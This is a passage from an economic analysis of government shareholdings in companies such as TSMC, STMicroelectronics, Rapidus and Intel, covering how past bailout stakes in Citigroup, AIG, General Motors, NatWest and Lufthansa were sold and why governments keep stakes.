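TSMC listed in Taipei in 1994, and its two big owners, the government's fund and Philips, wanted to sell. Trading there was too thin to absorb that many shares without pushing down the price, so in 1997 TSMC also listed in New York. Between 1998 and 2005 the fund sold several blocks to American investors, mainly because the treasury needed the money. Taipei Times (2004) reported that the government was facing a record budget deficit of NT$304 billion (US$9.3 billion). In the last sale, in August 2005, the fund, Philips and some TSMC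 executives together sold about $1.3 billion of shares.

The government's stake was then about 6.4%, and Chang asked it to stop selling shares. He thought TSMC needed a large shareholder, or another company might take it over. The fund agreed to pause, but a year later it was planning to sell more TSMC shares to help balance the budget, along with 185 million shares in Vanguard, a smaller chipmaker affiliated with TSMC (Taipei Times, 2006). The TSMC sale never happened. The fund held about 16% of Vanguard then and still did at the end of 2024.

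In the mid-2010s the government twice more budgeted for sales of TSMC shares. The legislature deleted the first plan, and the government never carried out the second. Legislators objected to selling shares that paid a steady dividend, and they turned out to be right. The plan they deleted would have sold 177 million shares for about NT$21 billion, or NT$121 each. By October 2023 the price was NT$533. At TSMC's current dividend of NT$7 a quarter, those shares would pay about NT$5 billion a year, almost a quarter of the planned proceeds.

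The National Development Fund, the Development Fund's successor, now pays the treasury mainly out of dividends and interest. These payments came to NT$28.4 billion in 2024 (National Development Fund, *2024 Annual Report*). The fund will receive NT$11.6 billion from a single quarterly TSMC dividend in January 2027 (Chang and Huang, 2026, *TSMC approves US$29.44 billion capital budget for expansion*). It remains TSMC's largest shareholder, and the head of Taiwan's economic planning agency represents it on the company's board (Focus Taiwan).

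The TSMC shares made up roughly 85% of the fund's assets at the end of 2024. Most fund managers would sell part of such a large holding to spread the risk, but a politician who did so could be blamed if the price kept rising. Years after the last sale, people online were still accusing one main party or the other of squandering TSMC, although both had sold shares while in government. Yeh Yin-hua, a finance professor and former member of the fund's committee, defends the sales. He says that founding investors normally start selling after a company lists, and that TSMC's other founding investors have sold all their shares.

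### STMicroelectronics

STMicroelectronics makes chips for cars, factories and phones. It began in 1987 as a merger of two chipmakers, one controlled by the French state and the other by the Italian state, with each side owning half. It listed in 1994, and share sales and dilution have since reduced the two governments' joint holding to 27.5%. The governments hold this stake through a company owned equally by Italy's economy ministry and France's public investment bank, Bpifrance.

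An agreement between the two government owners gives them more power than a 27.5% stake would suggest. Under the terms set out in STMicroelectronics' annual report for 2025, each government proposes three of the nine members of the supervisory board, which oversees the managers. The holding company can cast its votes only if both governments agree. The governments take turns proposing the board's chair, switching every three years.

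The agreement also discourages either government from selling first. The equal arrangement lasts only while each has at least 47.5% of the votes in the holding company. If one drops below that, the other can demand that the smaller holder's board members resign. If Italy sold nothing and votes in the holding company follow the ST shares behind them, France could sell only about 12 million shares, or 1.3% of ST, before losing its equal say. Both governments are otherwise largely free to sell, though not to any of ST's ten biggest competitors except in a public offer. The agreement lasts as long as both are shareholders.

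Sharing control has led to open disputes. In April 2025 Italy proposed Marcello Sala, a senior economy ministry official, for ST's board. Board decisions need the support of three quarters of the members, or seven of nine, so any three can block one. The three independent members rejected Sala even though the French members supported him, according to Reuters' *STMicro independent board members block appointment of Italy's Sala* (2025). Italy also wanted to replace the chief executive, Jean-Marc Chery, during a long fall in demand for ST's products, but France supported him (Reuters' *STMicro rejects call to let shareholders vote on Italian board candidate* (2025)).

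The two sides settled their dispute that autumn. ST promised not to slash jobs in Italy and accepted two new Italian candidates for its board, the diplomat Armando Varricchio and the former ST executive Orio Bellezza, as reported in The Star's *STMicro names new Italian board members, defusing tension with Rome* (2025). STMicroelectronics announced that Varricchio took over as chair in May 2026 from Nicolas Dufourcq, the head of Bpifrance.

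The dispute may have affected how ST cuts costs. Up to 2,800 people will leave voluntarily over three years, and the company has promised that the overall impact will be "broadly equivalent between Italy and France" (Il Sole 24 Ore). A company without these owners would have had no reason to promise an even split, although it could also be the cheapest option.

If the two governments deadlock, the owners' agreement lets either offer its half to the other, and if neither wants to buy, both must look for an outside buyer. The 2025 dispute didn't go that far. Chang's argument for keeping a state shareholder, that it deters a takeover, is also weaker at ST because an independent foundation can respond to a hostile bid by buying enough new preference shares to hold more than a third of the votes for up to two years.

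### China's chip funds

China has invested far more in chipmakers than Taiwan or Europe have, through a series of national funds known as the Big Fund. The first raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, the second about 204 billion in 2019, and the third 344 billion (roughly $47 billion) in 2024. The finance ministry, state banks and state-owned companies provide most of the money, and the funds buy minority stakes in companies such as the chipmaker SMIC.

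Unlike Taiwan, China planned an exit from the start. Its first chip fund had five years to invest and five years to sell, with a possible five-year extension. In December 2019 the fund announced its first sales, of up to 1% of each of three listed chip companies, and it has sold more since. But Beijing was also creating larger funds, so the state's total holdings in the industry kept growing.

Some of the investments failed. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip group controlled by one of China's leading universities and backed by the Big Fund, defaulted on its bonds in 2020 and went through a court-led restructuring. In 2022, anti-corruption investigators targeted the Big Fund's head, Ding Wenwu, and several managers of its investments. In 2025, a court gave Unigroup's former chairman, Zhao Weiguo, a suspended death sentence for corruption. HSMC, a Wuhan chipmaker backed by the local government, planned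 to spend 128 billion yuan but collapsed without producing any chips.

Yasheng Huang, an MIT economist, told Open to Debate that copying China would mean using three times as much capital for each unit of output. Defenders of the funds can reply that investors in new technology expect many failures, and that SMIC has become one of the world's largest contract chipmakers despite American export controls. The corruption is weak evidence against shareholdings in particular, since officials can steal from a grant programme too. But the shareholdings did give fund managers valuable decisions they could sell for bribes, such as which company to buy and at what price.

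### One per cent and a board seat

The Chinese state has taken tiny stakes with special rights, called special management shares, in Chinese internet companies. President Xi Jinping encouraged them in 2013 so that media companies could raise private and foreign money while the state kept some control, according to Sayari (2026), a corporate-data company. In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to ask for at least 1% of the company, a board seat and the right to review content.

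The stakes are usually in a subsidiary rather than the parent company. In April 2021 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, sold 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary to a state-owned company, and Wu Shugang, a government official, joined the subsidiary's board (South China Morning Post's *Chinese government takes minority stake, board seat*). That subsidiary holds some of the licences for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the news app Toutiao. NDTV reported that the buyer belongs to three state bodies, including a fund backed by the main internet regulator, and that there is a similar stake in a unit of the social network Weibo.

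In January 2023 a company linked to the same regulator bought 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, which appointed a new director with the same name as one of the regulator's officials. People familiar with the deal said it was meant to tighten control over content on Alibaba's video site and web browser (The Irish Times' *China moves to take golden shares in Alibaba and Tencent units* (2023)). Officials were also discussing a stake in one of Tencent's main Chinese units.

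The Chinese state's 1% stake in one Alibaba subsidiary gives it a negligible claim on Alibaba's profits, so in financial terms Huang is right to count Alibaba among China's successful companies that the state doesn't own. But officials have gained influence over what the company publishes, which the size of the stake doesn't reflect.

The state could sell a 1% stake in a day, and the proceeds would barely affect public finances. The regulator would lose a director but could still withdraw the app's licence, so managers would have nearly as much reason to listen to it as before.

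### Rapidus

Japan's government owns most of the chipmaker Rapidus, measured by money invested, but uses few votes unless the company gets into trouble. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota, Sony and NTT, founded Rapidus in 2022 (Kwon, *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*, 2026). It aims to make chips in Japan as advanced as those of TSMC and Samsung. In February 2026 the government invested 100 billion yen and 32 companies invested 167.6 billion (Jiji Press, *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*, 2026). By June the government had raised its total to 250 billion yen (around $1.6 billion).

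The Japanese government has provided about 60% of Rapidus's funding but normally limits itself to 11.5% of the votes. The industry ministry, METI, set this cap one percentage point above the largest private shareholder's voting share, which makes the government the largest voter. Adnkronos' *Japan Govt Invests More in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2026) reports that the government's share of the votes can rise to 60% if Rapidus gets into financial difficulty.

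The Japanese government also has a golden share in Rapidus that it can use at any time. The share lets it veto the appointment of directors, changes to the company's charter or a decision to dissolve it, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt to Invest 100 B. Yen in Chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). Experts quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus* wanted the government to clarify whether the state or the private owners are in charge.

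The American warrant on Intel works in almost the opposite way, giving the government the most leverage when Intel's shares are high, whereas Japan's rights are greatest when Rapidus is weakest. Japan's approach protects taxpayers from managers wasting their money. But it also means that the government would take control just when few investors wanted to buy its Rapidus shares, and when selling them would look like giving up on the company.

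The government's shares are also a small part of its support for Rapidus, which had received about 2.4 trillion yen for research by June 2026, almost ten times the government's investment in shares (The Nation). The government is considering giving Rapidus state-owned assets at its factory site in return for more shares. METI (2026) also wants private lenders to provide at least 2 trillion yen, partly with government guarantees. Banks won't lend that much unless Rapidus has enough capital of its own, which is one reason the ministry plans to invest another 400 billion yen by fiscal 2029 (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus*, 2026). If Rapidus failed, the government would lose its investment in shares and have to repay the guaranteed loans.

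The closest thing to an exit term is the plan to list Rapidus on the stock market around fiscal 2031. Before then it has to start mass production, due in fiscal 2027, and generate more cash than it spends. METI's published milestones end with the listing and don't include a sale of the government's shares. The government could also keep its veto after the listing. Japan's industry minister has held a golden share in Inpex, a listed oil and gas company, for about twenty years.

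### Newer investments in AI

South Korea's National Growth Fund, launched in December 2025, is the largest of the new programmes. It aims to provide 150 trillion won (about $100 billion) over five years to industries such as AI and chips. About a tenth of that is for buying shares in companies directly. Another 35 trillion won goes through investment funds, and the rest is for infrastructure and low-interest loans. The loans will end as borrowers repay them, but the government will have to decide when to sell the shares.

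Britain's £500 million AI fund can expect to sell its stake in a start-up when the start-up lists or another company buys it, as venture capital funds usually do. The British government has already left a chipmaker through a sale. It set up Inmos in 1978 to reduce dependence on foreigners, and sold its entire stake to a British company, Thorn EMI, in 1984. In 1989 Thorn EMI sold Inmos to the company that became ST, which then belonged largely to the French and Italian states.

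In France, Bpifrance has a small stake in Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, alongside private investors. The state also agreed in 2025 to buy Bull, the supercomputer business of the struggling IT company Atos, for up to €410 million. Bpifrance could sell its Mistral shares to almost any investor. Bull will be much harder to sell, because France uses its supercomputers to simulate nuclear weapons and would want to approve any buyer.

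Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX owns shares in the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after the launch of ChatGPT, and MGX is aiming for more than $100 billion of assets (Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026)). In February 2026 it was one of the lead investors in Anthropic's funding round. MGX could sell its shares without putting local factories or jobs at risk, because it is investing abroad. It would need a private buyer for its OpenAI shares because OpenAI isn't listed yet. Abu Dhabi may also value the relationships that come with the shares, as it needs American export licences for the chips in its own AI data centres.

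### Which stakes shrank and which lasted

| Holding | At the start | Latest | Special rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC (Taiwan) | 48.3% | 6.4% | None |
| ST (France and Italy) | 100% | 27.5% | Six of nine board nominees |
| ByteDance unit (China) | 1% | No reported sale | Board seat |
| Rapidus (Japan) | 100bn yen | 250bn yen | Golden share, up to 60% of votes |

Both of the older stakes shrank as TSMC and ST issued new shares to expand, and the companies' stock market listings made it easy for the governments to sell. Taiwan lost little power when its stake in TSMC fell from about 20% to 6%, because it held ordinary shares with no special rights. France and Italy have kept enough shares to fill two thirds of ST's board, and if either sold much of its stake alone, it would lose its equal say with the other.

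Issuing new shares doesn't dilute a board seat or a veto. If ByteDance's subsidiary issued enough new shares to cut the state's 1% to 0.5%, the state could still have its director. A growing company that keeps issuing shares may therefore slowly unwind an ordinary state shareholding while leaving special rights in place.

The two older cases are a small sample, and both companies succeeded. Their success may have made the shares easier to sell, but it may also have made politicians want to keep the last of them. Judging by these cases, the American stake in Intel should be one of the easier ones to reduce, because it consists of ordinary shares in a listed company and gives the government no board seat. The American government's veto over US Steel is more like China's special management shares. Even in Taiwan, where the treasury was eager to sell, 18 years passed between the first investment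 and the last sale.

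## How have governments sold large stakes before?

The US government has bailed out and partly owned big companies several times since the 1970s, and it has usually managed to sell its stakes. It sold its holdings in the railway Conrail, the bank Citigroup, the insurer AIG and General Motors, as well as its Chrysler warrants. Germany bought a fifth of the airline Lufthansa during the Covid pandemic and sold its last shares about two years later. Britain took nearly 17 years to sell its entire stake in the bank NatWest, which was called Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) when the state rescued it.

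| Company | Public money | Largest holding | Main ways of selling | Years | Official result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrysler | $1.2bn of loans guaranteed | Warrants for 14.4m shares | Auction | 1980–83 | $311m gain |
| Conrail | Over $10bn, adjusted for inflation | 85% | Public offering | 1976–87 | About $1.9bn recovered |
| Citigroup | $45bn | 27% | Trading plans, public offering | 2008–10 | $12bn gain |
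| AIG | $182bn committed | 92% | Six public offerings | 2008–12 | $22.7bn gain |
| General Motors | $50.2bn | 60.8% | Public offering, buyback, trading plans | 2008–13 | $10.5bn loss |
| NatWest | £45.5bn | 84.4% | Block sales, buybacks, trading plan | 2008–25 | £10.5bn loss |
| Lufthansa | €306m for the shares | 20% | Sales to investors, ending with a block sale | 2020–22 | €760m gain |

### Why some sales made money

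The purchase price explains much of the difference. In 2009 the US Treasury swapped $25 billion of preferred shares in Citigroup for common shares at $3.25 each and sold them for an average of $4.14, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Taxpayers Receive $10.5 Billion in Proceeds Today from Final Sale*. Dividends, interest and sales of other securities supplied the rest of the $12 billion gain. Germany paid €306 million for a fifth of Lufthansa, which valued the whole airline at only about €1.5 billion. It sold the shares for €1.07 billion, Malay Mail (2022) reported.

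Governments have sold some large stakes at a loss. The US Treasury's General Motors shares had effectively cost it $43.52 each, and it never sold any for more than $38.32, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*. Britain paid 502 pence a share to rescue RBS and sold at an average of roughly 285 pence. Both governments were paying what they thought it took to keep the company alive, rather than trying to make an investment.

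Official results also tend to leave out what the government paid to borrow the money. Britain put £20.3 billion into another bank, Lloyds, and reported a gain of about £900 million when it sold the last shares in 2017. The National Audit Office included financing costs in *The return of Lloyds Banking Group to private ownership* (2018) and found a loss of between £3.2 billion and £5.9 billion, depending on the interest rate it used. Including these costs would also make NatWest's £10.5 billion loss a good deal larger.

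The Federal Reserve earned $17.7 billion of the government's $22.7 billion gain on AIG, and the Treasury earned the other $5 billion. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023) reports that TARP, the 2008 rescue fund, lost $15.2 billion on AIG, while the Treasury made $17.5 billion on AIG shares it had received outside TARP. That is a net gain of $2.3 billion rather than $5 billion. The difference is probably mostly interest, which the budget's estimates of lifetime cost include.

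Conrail, formed from seven bankrupt railways, can't have repaid what the US government spent rescuing it, however the sums are counted. But it was a much better business by the time of the sale. It lost $400 million in 1978 and made more than $500 million before tax in 1984, after cutting its workforce from about 100,000 to 40,000 (Congressional Research Service, 1985).

### Selling a little every day

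Under a trading plan, a government gives a broker written instructions to sell shares on the stock exchange gradually, over months or years. The instructions set a minimum price and limit the volume so that the sales don't push the price down. NatWest's limit was 15% of all the shares traded during the plan, according to Cyprus Mail's *Britain unveils plan to return NatWest to majority private control* (2021).

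Setting the rules in advance also protects the government from accusations of insider trading, because an official who learns that the company is about to report a large loss can't speed up the sales.

In 2010 the Treasury sold about 5.3 billion of its 7.7 billion Citigroup shares this way, through a broker. The fees were low. The broker earned 0.3 cents a share on electronic trades, while the banks that handled the final public offering earned about 1.8 cents, according to American Banker's *Morgan Stanley, Others to Get $42.3M in Citi Share-Sale Fees*. But price limits slowed the sales. By late July the Treasury still had 5.1 billion shares and only five months left of the year it had given itself to sell them, according to Fortune's *Treasury selling more Citi stock* (2010). It met its deadline only by selling the last 2.4 billion in a single public offering in December.

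A plan can also stall if the share price stays below the floor, as it did for long stretches of the first Lloyds plan, when the broker sold nothing. Officials could have lowered the floor, but then they would have been selling at a price they had judged unfair.

Even so, the Lloyds plans did well. The National Audit Office compared them with more than 680 million hypothetical alternatives, each consisting of four large block sales on different dates at a 4% discount, and found it "highly unlikely" that block sales would have raised more. But this result covers only one bank over one period. A plan that starts just before a long slide will do worse than a quick sale, because the government still holds most of its shares as the price falls.

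### Selling a block overnight

A block sale takes hours. After the market closes, banks offer a large number of shares to pension funds and other big investors, collect their bids, set a price at which all the shares will sell, and divide the shares among the buyers. Bankers call this an accelerated bookbuild.

Britain sold its first 630 million RBS shares in August 2015 for 330 pence each. That was 8 pence below the market price, which cost the taxpayer about £50 million on a £2.1 billion sale. Investors had asked for 2.4 times as many shares as were on offer. The National Audit Office noted in *The first sale of shares in Royal Bank of Scotland* (2017) that similar sales in the previous year had needed a larger discount, averaging 4.3%. The financial advisers charged £1, apparently hoping for more profitable work later, and a government selling something less prominent shouldn't expect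 such a low fee.

Few days are suitable for a block sale. Officials may know things about the company that other investors don't, and the law then forbids the state to sell. Britain also avoided the weeks before RBS's results and before its own budgets. Only 23% of the demand for RBS shares came from the long-term investors the government most wanted as owners.

But the discount let the government lock in a price. RBS shares fell below 330 pence after September 2015 and averaged 234 pence in early 2017, so selling slowly would have lost the government far more than the 8-pence discount on most of the shares.

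Germany sold its last 74.4 million Lufthansa shares in a block sale in September 2022, according to Lufthansa Group's *Stabilization of Deutsche Lufthansa AG successfully completed*. The sale raised €455 million. Lufthansa's shares traded 4.4% lower afterwards (Gulf News' *Germany sells full stake in Lufthansa at 760 million profit*), which reduced the value of other shareholders' holdings, at least for the day.

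### Public offerings

A public offering takes weeks or months to prepare. The company publishes a prospectus describing its business and risks, banks sound out investors, and the government and the banks agree a price. The banks usually buy the shares from the government and resell them, so they risk being left with any they can't sell. This is the standard method for a company that isn't yet on the stock market, as was the case with Conrail and the reorganised General Motors.

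A dispute over method delayed the sale of Conrail. For almost two years the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, wanted to sell it to a rival railway, Norfolk Southern, while leading members of Congress insisted on a public offering (Heritage Foundation's *The Conrail Sale*). Norfolk Southern withdrew in August 1986. That October Congress passed a law ordering a public offering and giving the department 30 days to hire the banks, and the sale took place in March 1987. Investors paid $28 a share, and the price closed at $30.75 on the first day, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). The buyers therefore gained about $160 million that taxpayers might have received.

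When General Motors returned to the stock market in November 2010, the US Treasury sold more than 412 million shares, which cut its stake from 60.8% to about a third. It then sold nothing for two years. The Treasury sold its AIG stake faster, going from 92% to zero in six offerings over 19 months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Treasury sells remaining shares of AIG*. It sold the last 234 million shares at $32.50 each, 2.6% below the previous day's close of $33.36 (CNNMoney's *Treasury sells remaining AIG shares* (2012)). That discount cost it about $200 million.

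A government can sell shares to ordinary savers as well as institutions. Britain's previous government planned to do this with NatWest, but its successor cancelled the plan in 2024 because the discount needed to attract small investors would have cost hundreds of millions of pounds, according to the UK government's *Government completes exit from NatWest*. A government may think such a discount worthwhile if it wants more people to own shares, but not if it only wants to sell.

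### Selling back to the company

The simplest buyer is sometimes the company itself. In December 2012, General Motors bought 200 million of its own shares from the Treasury for $5.5 billion, or $27.50 each (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Announces Intent to Fully Exit GM Investment*, 2012). That was about 8% above the market price. GM had a reason to pay this premium, because its market research suggested that government ownership was putting off car buyers (Salisbury Post, *GM to buy back 200M shares as part of government exit*).

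NatWest bought shares from the British government five times between 2021 and 2024, for about £5.8 billion in total. In the first deal it paid the previous day's closing price, 190.5 pence a share, so the state gave no discount (UKGI's *NatWest Group*).

When a company buys back shares from a government, it normally cancels them, so the government's percentage falls less than it would if another investor bought them. Suppose a state owns 60 of a company's 100 shares and sells 5 back to the company. It now owns 55 of 95, or 57.9%. Selling the 5 shares to another investor would have reduced its stake to 55%.

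Buybacks also use up cash that a bank needs as a cushion against losses and a manufacturer may need for factories. The company negotiates the price with an owner that may also regulate it, so outsiders have good reason to ask whether either side got a favour.

### Auctioning warrants

Shares in a listed company have a public price, but warrants often don't, because their value depends on estimates of the share price years from now. An auction gets around this by having bidders make those estimates themselves.

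When Congress guaranteed Chrysler's loans in 1980, the government received warrants to buy 14.4 million shares at $13 each. Chrysler recovered and repaid the loans, and in September 1983 the government auctioned the warrants. Chrysler won with a bid of $311 million, or about $21.60 a warrant. The company had an extra reason to bid high, since any other winner could have made it issue 14.4 million new shares at $13. The Treasury later auctioned warrants from its bank rescues, including about $950 million worth in JPMorgan Chase. An auction needs several serious bidders, and warrants in a small or obscure company might not attract them.

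Some critics thought Chrysler returned to profit only because Washington had pressed Japan to limit its car exports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chrysler Corporation Loan Guarantee Act of 1979*. If they were right, American car buyers paid for some of the taxpayers' $311 million gain through higher prices.

### What made governments sell

All seven rescues began with companies that had failed or were about to, so officials had a fairly clear idea of when each rescue was complete. One of the Treasury's principles for TARP was to "dispose of investments as soon as practicable", and in 2012 the official in charge, Timothy Massad, said the government shouldn't own stakes in private companies "for an indefinite period of time" (Fox Business' *GM to buy stake from Treasury, which plans full exit*).

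The companies were keen to be rid of the government as well, which I suspect mattered more than the principle.

TARP rules limited executives' pay at General Motors, banned the company from owning corporate jets and required it to file extra reports. These rules stopped applying when the Treasury sold its last share. The conditions on Lufthansa also ended when the German government sold its last shares, according to the Centre for Aviation's *German Govt sells remaining Deutsche Lufthansa AG stake* (2022).

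Several rescue laws had end dates, but most of these applied to new aid. The power to guarantee Chrysler's loans expired at the end of 1983, and the Treasury's power to make new TARP commitments lapsed in October 2010. Neither law set a date by which the government had to sell. Still, after October 2010 the TARP office couldn't put new money into a struggling holding, and its remaining work was mostly managing and selling what it already had. By contrast, when Germany bought its Lufthansa shares, it agreed to sell them by October 2023, and it finished 13 months early.

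In each of the rescues since 2008, dedicated officials managed the shares. The US Treasury had its Office of Financial Stability, Germany had a stabilisation fund, and Britain set up a company, UK Financial Investments, to manage its bank shares at arm's length from ministers. The company's independence was limited, because it needed the British Treasury's approval for every sale, and the two often gave ministers joint advice that made it hard to tell their views apart.

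GAO audited TARP's accounts every year for 15 years and made more than 70 recommendations, most of which the Treasury adopted. TARP's special inspector general put the loss on General Motors at $11.2 billion, including an $826 million claim that the Treasury had written off (Washington Examiner's *Gov’t report says US lost $11.2B on GM bailout* (2014)). The $10.5 billion in the table subtracts the income the Treasury earned from the investment.

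Audits can make it politically safer to sell at a loss, though they don't force a sale. A minister who sold RBS shares at 330 pence when they had cost 502 was open to attack, but he could cite the National Audit Office's verdict that the sale was good value. Audits also show the total cost of the rescues. TARP's lifetime cost was $31.1 billion. Its housing programmes, which homeowners never had to repay, cost $31.4 billion, so its investments in banks, insurers and carmakers roughly broke even.

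### Why NatWest took 17 years

Britain took its stake in NatWest in an emergency, and the stake had separate managers and auditors, but the government did not sell its last share until 30 May 2025. By then, the US government still controlled the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and the German government still owned part of Commerzbank. All these interventions dated from the 2008 financial crisis.

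Britain sold no RBS shares until 6.8 years after it bailed out the bank. The National Audit Office blames uncertainty over new banking rules, the bank's restructuring and the lawsuits against it. The government planned to follow the 2015 sale with others that would reduce its stake to a minority by 2020. In November 2016 it put further sales on hold until the bank had dealt with its old legal problems. It sold one more block in 2018, but the pandemic then prevented it from meeting the 2020 target. Its stake fell below half in March 2022.

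General Motors is a useful comparison, because its shares were also worth less than the government had paid. The Treasury announced in December 2012 that it would sell all its shares within 12 to 15 months, and it finished in 12. It lost about 21% of its investment. Britain took more than a decade longer to sell and lost about 23%, even after counting dividends and fees.

GM's shares rose to nearly $42 after the Treasury left, still below what they had cost, so waiting a few more months would have reduced the loss without eliminating it. The two companies' situations differed, though, because GM had shed many of its old debts in bankruptcy while RBS still faced its lawsuits. By 2015 the bank had set aside £4.8 billion for these and similar costs. The government's advisers thought it would need more than £10 billion, and even that proved too low. Few investors want to buy a bank that faces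 costs of unknown size, so some of Britain's delay was probably unavoidable.

Britain had no set date for selling its stake. Reynolds (2025), the minister who announced the last sale, told Parliament that the government had sold only when doing so was value for money. That rule is sensible for a single sale, but it always allows a government to wait for a better price.

### How the stakes of 2025–26 compare

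Few of these conditions apply to the stakes the US government has bought since 2025. Most of the companies weren't failing, so there is no recovery to wait for. Lufthansa's deal set a deadline for selling the stake, whereas Intel's barred a sale until August 2026.

No separate body manages the shares, and nobody publishes audited yearly accounts for the whole portfolio as the TARP office did.

The Commerce Department also has fewer ways to sell. It can sell its Intel shares only through offerings, not through a trading plan, which sold most of the Citigroup shares and raised more than half of NatWest's proceeds. An offering needn't be expensive. At AIG's discount of 2.6%, selling the $16.7 billion of Intel shares that the department owned outright in late November would cost it about $430 million. The earlier sales are a weaker guide to selling the smaller holdings, because none of the seven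 companies was a start-up.

In other ways the Intel stake should be easier to sell than any of the earlier stakes. The government owns about 8% of the company, compared with 27% of Citigroup and 92% of AIG, and it has a large profit, so nobody would have to defend a loss. The Treasury began selling its Citigroup shares nine months after it received them, when they were worth about a quarter more than it had paid. In late September 2026, a month after the ban ended, Intel was trading at nearly six times what the government paid, but the Commerce Department had kept its shares.

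## What makes a stake hard to give up?

The Commerce Department has been free to sell Intel shares since 27 August 2026, and three months later it had sold none. On the CFR podcast in July, Mallaby assumed that Washington would keep the stake and concluded that taxpayers would never see the paper gain as cash. Lincicome also thinks a sale is unlikely, because private investors would sell after the government did. Three months is a short time, but governments have kept other stakes for decades after the emergencies that led to them. Some, but not all, of their reasons apply to Intel.

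### Finding enough buyers

Selling too many shares at once drives down the price, so traders often limit themselves to about a tenth of each day's trading. In the months after the Intel deal, an average of roughly 100 million Intel shares traded each day. At a tenth of that volume, the government would need about nine weeks to sell all 433.3 million of its shares. If trading were half as heavy, it would need about four months.

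Intel's agreement rules out this kind of daily selling and allows only offerings to many buyers at once. But Intel raised almost $20 billion in one such offering in August 2026, more than the roughly $16.7 billion that the government's outright shares were worth in late November. The government could probably sell them all in a single offering, though investors who bought in August and lost about 40% may want a bigger discount next time.

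Stakes in smaller companies are harder to sell. If a state owned 16 million of a mining company's 160 million shares, and 400,000 shares changed hands each day, selling at a tenth of that volume would take 400 trading days, or about 19 months. Datta notes that selling a large holding all at once could move the market or force the government to accept a discount. Shares in start-ups such as xLight aren't publicly traded, so the government has to wait for a stock market listing, a takeover or a private buyer.

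### Selling the shares without the support

Part of Intel's share price may reflect a belief that Washington will steer customers to the company and rescue it if necessary. If investors think that support depends on the government's stake, announcing a sale would lower the price the government could get for its shares.

On 10 August 2026 the government's Intel stake was worth about $42 billion, including the shares in escrow. If announcing a sale cut Intel's share price by 20%, the government would lose $8.4 billion on paper before selling any shares. Intel's market value would fall by about $98 billion, and other shareholders would bear roughly $90 billion of that, which would give them a strong reason to lobby against the sale.

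The government would still make a large profit, because it paid $8.9 billion for shares that would be worth $33.6 billion. Keeping the stake wouldn't save the $8.4 billion for taxpayers, because they can collect it only if the government sells. A government that hid its plans might get the higher price, but the buyers would be paying for support that was about to end.

Past announcements have hurt share prices much less than this. Lufthansa's shares fell 4.4% after Germany sold its last block. General Motors' shares rose more than 6% on the day in 2012 when the US Treasury announced it would sell its whole stake, although GM was also buying back a large block of its own shares. Both companies were emerging from rescues, and GM thought government ownership was driving customers away. Intel's investors are more likely to see the government as an asset, so Intel's shares might fall more.

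Intel's share price fell by about 41% between 10 August and 27 November while the government kept its shares. If that wiped out most of the political premium that Lincicome's institute had estimated, a sale now would do less harm to the price than one in the summer. But officials would have to explain why they sold at $57 rather than $97. When the price is low, they want to wait for the next boom, and once it comes, they are afraid that selling would end it.

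### Waiting to get the money back

The price a government paid for a share has no effect on what it is worth today, but investors are reluctant to sell at a loss. In a 1998 study, Terrance Odean examined 10,000 accounts at an American discount broker. On days when these investors sold something, they sold 14.8% of the holdings that had gained value but only 9.8% of those that had lost it.

Officials have more reason than private investors to avoid selling at a loss. The sale turns a paper loss into a real one, and newspapers will name the minister responsible when they report it. If the minister waits, the price may recover, or a successor may have to take the loss instead.

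The share price at which a government breaks even depends heavily on which costs it counts, as Germany's stake in Commerzbank shows. The state put €18.2 billion into the bank in 2008 and 2009 and got €13.15 billion back by 2013. The finance ministry calculated the break-even price for the remaining 142 million shares in a written answer to members of parliament, the Bundestag's *16 Jahre Bundesbeteiligung an der Commerzbank und die geplante Übernahme* (2024). The state's rescue fund was still €2.77 billion short after counting fees, dividends and an earlier share sale. It would break even at €19.48 a share, or at €32.13 if it also counted about €1.8 billion of its own borrowing costs. The shares were worth about €16.30 each at the time of the answer.

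Waiting brought a higher price in this case, as Commerzbank's shares passed €32 in 2025. But they rose partly because of a possible takeover that the German government was trying to stop. The government had sold its first block in September 2024 at €13.20, well below either target, so a loss can delay a sale without making it impossible.

With the Intel stake, an official would be more likely to take the blame for selling too early, as Taiwanese politicians did over TSMC.

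### Companies that count on a rescue

János Kornai, a Hungarian economist, introduced the term "soft budget constraint" around 1980 to explain why state companies in socialist countries wasted so much. A company with a hard budget constraint has to cover its costs from sales, savings and loans it can repay, or it closes. The constraint becomes soft when managers expect somebody else, usually the state, to cover any shortfall. They then take on projects they would otherwise refuse.

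Kornai and Ágnes Matits studied the accounts of Hungary's state companies between 1975 and 1982. A company's profit before taxes and subsidies was a poor predictor of its profit afterwards, because the state took money from successful companies and gave it to weak ones. Managers gained more by bargaining with ministries than by cutting costs.

A state can keep funding a bad project without being foolish or corrupt. Suppose it has spent $1 billion on a half-finished chip factory. Finishing the factory will take another $400 million, and it will then be worth $600 million. If the state stops, it loses the whole $1 billion. If it continues, it loses $800 million in total, so continuing is the sensible choice. But managers who foresee this can propose the factory with an unrealistically low budget, knowing that the state will pay the rest. Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin formalized this logic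 in 1995. They added that a company with many small lenders is less likely to get more money, because its lenders find it difficult to agree on a second round of funding.

The British government took a controlling stake in the carmaker British Leyland in 1975, when the company was running out of money. Margaret Thatcher's government disliked state ownership and subsidies, but in 1981 it still gave the company £990 million, because closing it would have eliminated too many jobs at the company and its suppliers. The government did not sell the business until 1988.

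Datta raises the same difficulty about the American stakes. If a company the government partly owns needs more capital to survive, the government can invest again, perhaps "throwing good money after bad", or accept dilution, or risk losing an industry it has called strategic. He doubts that any rule written in advance can settle such cases.

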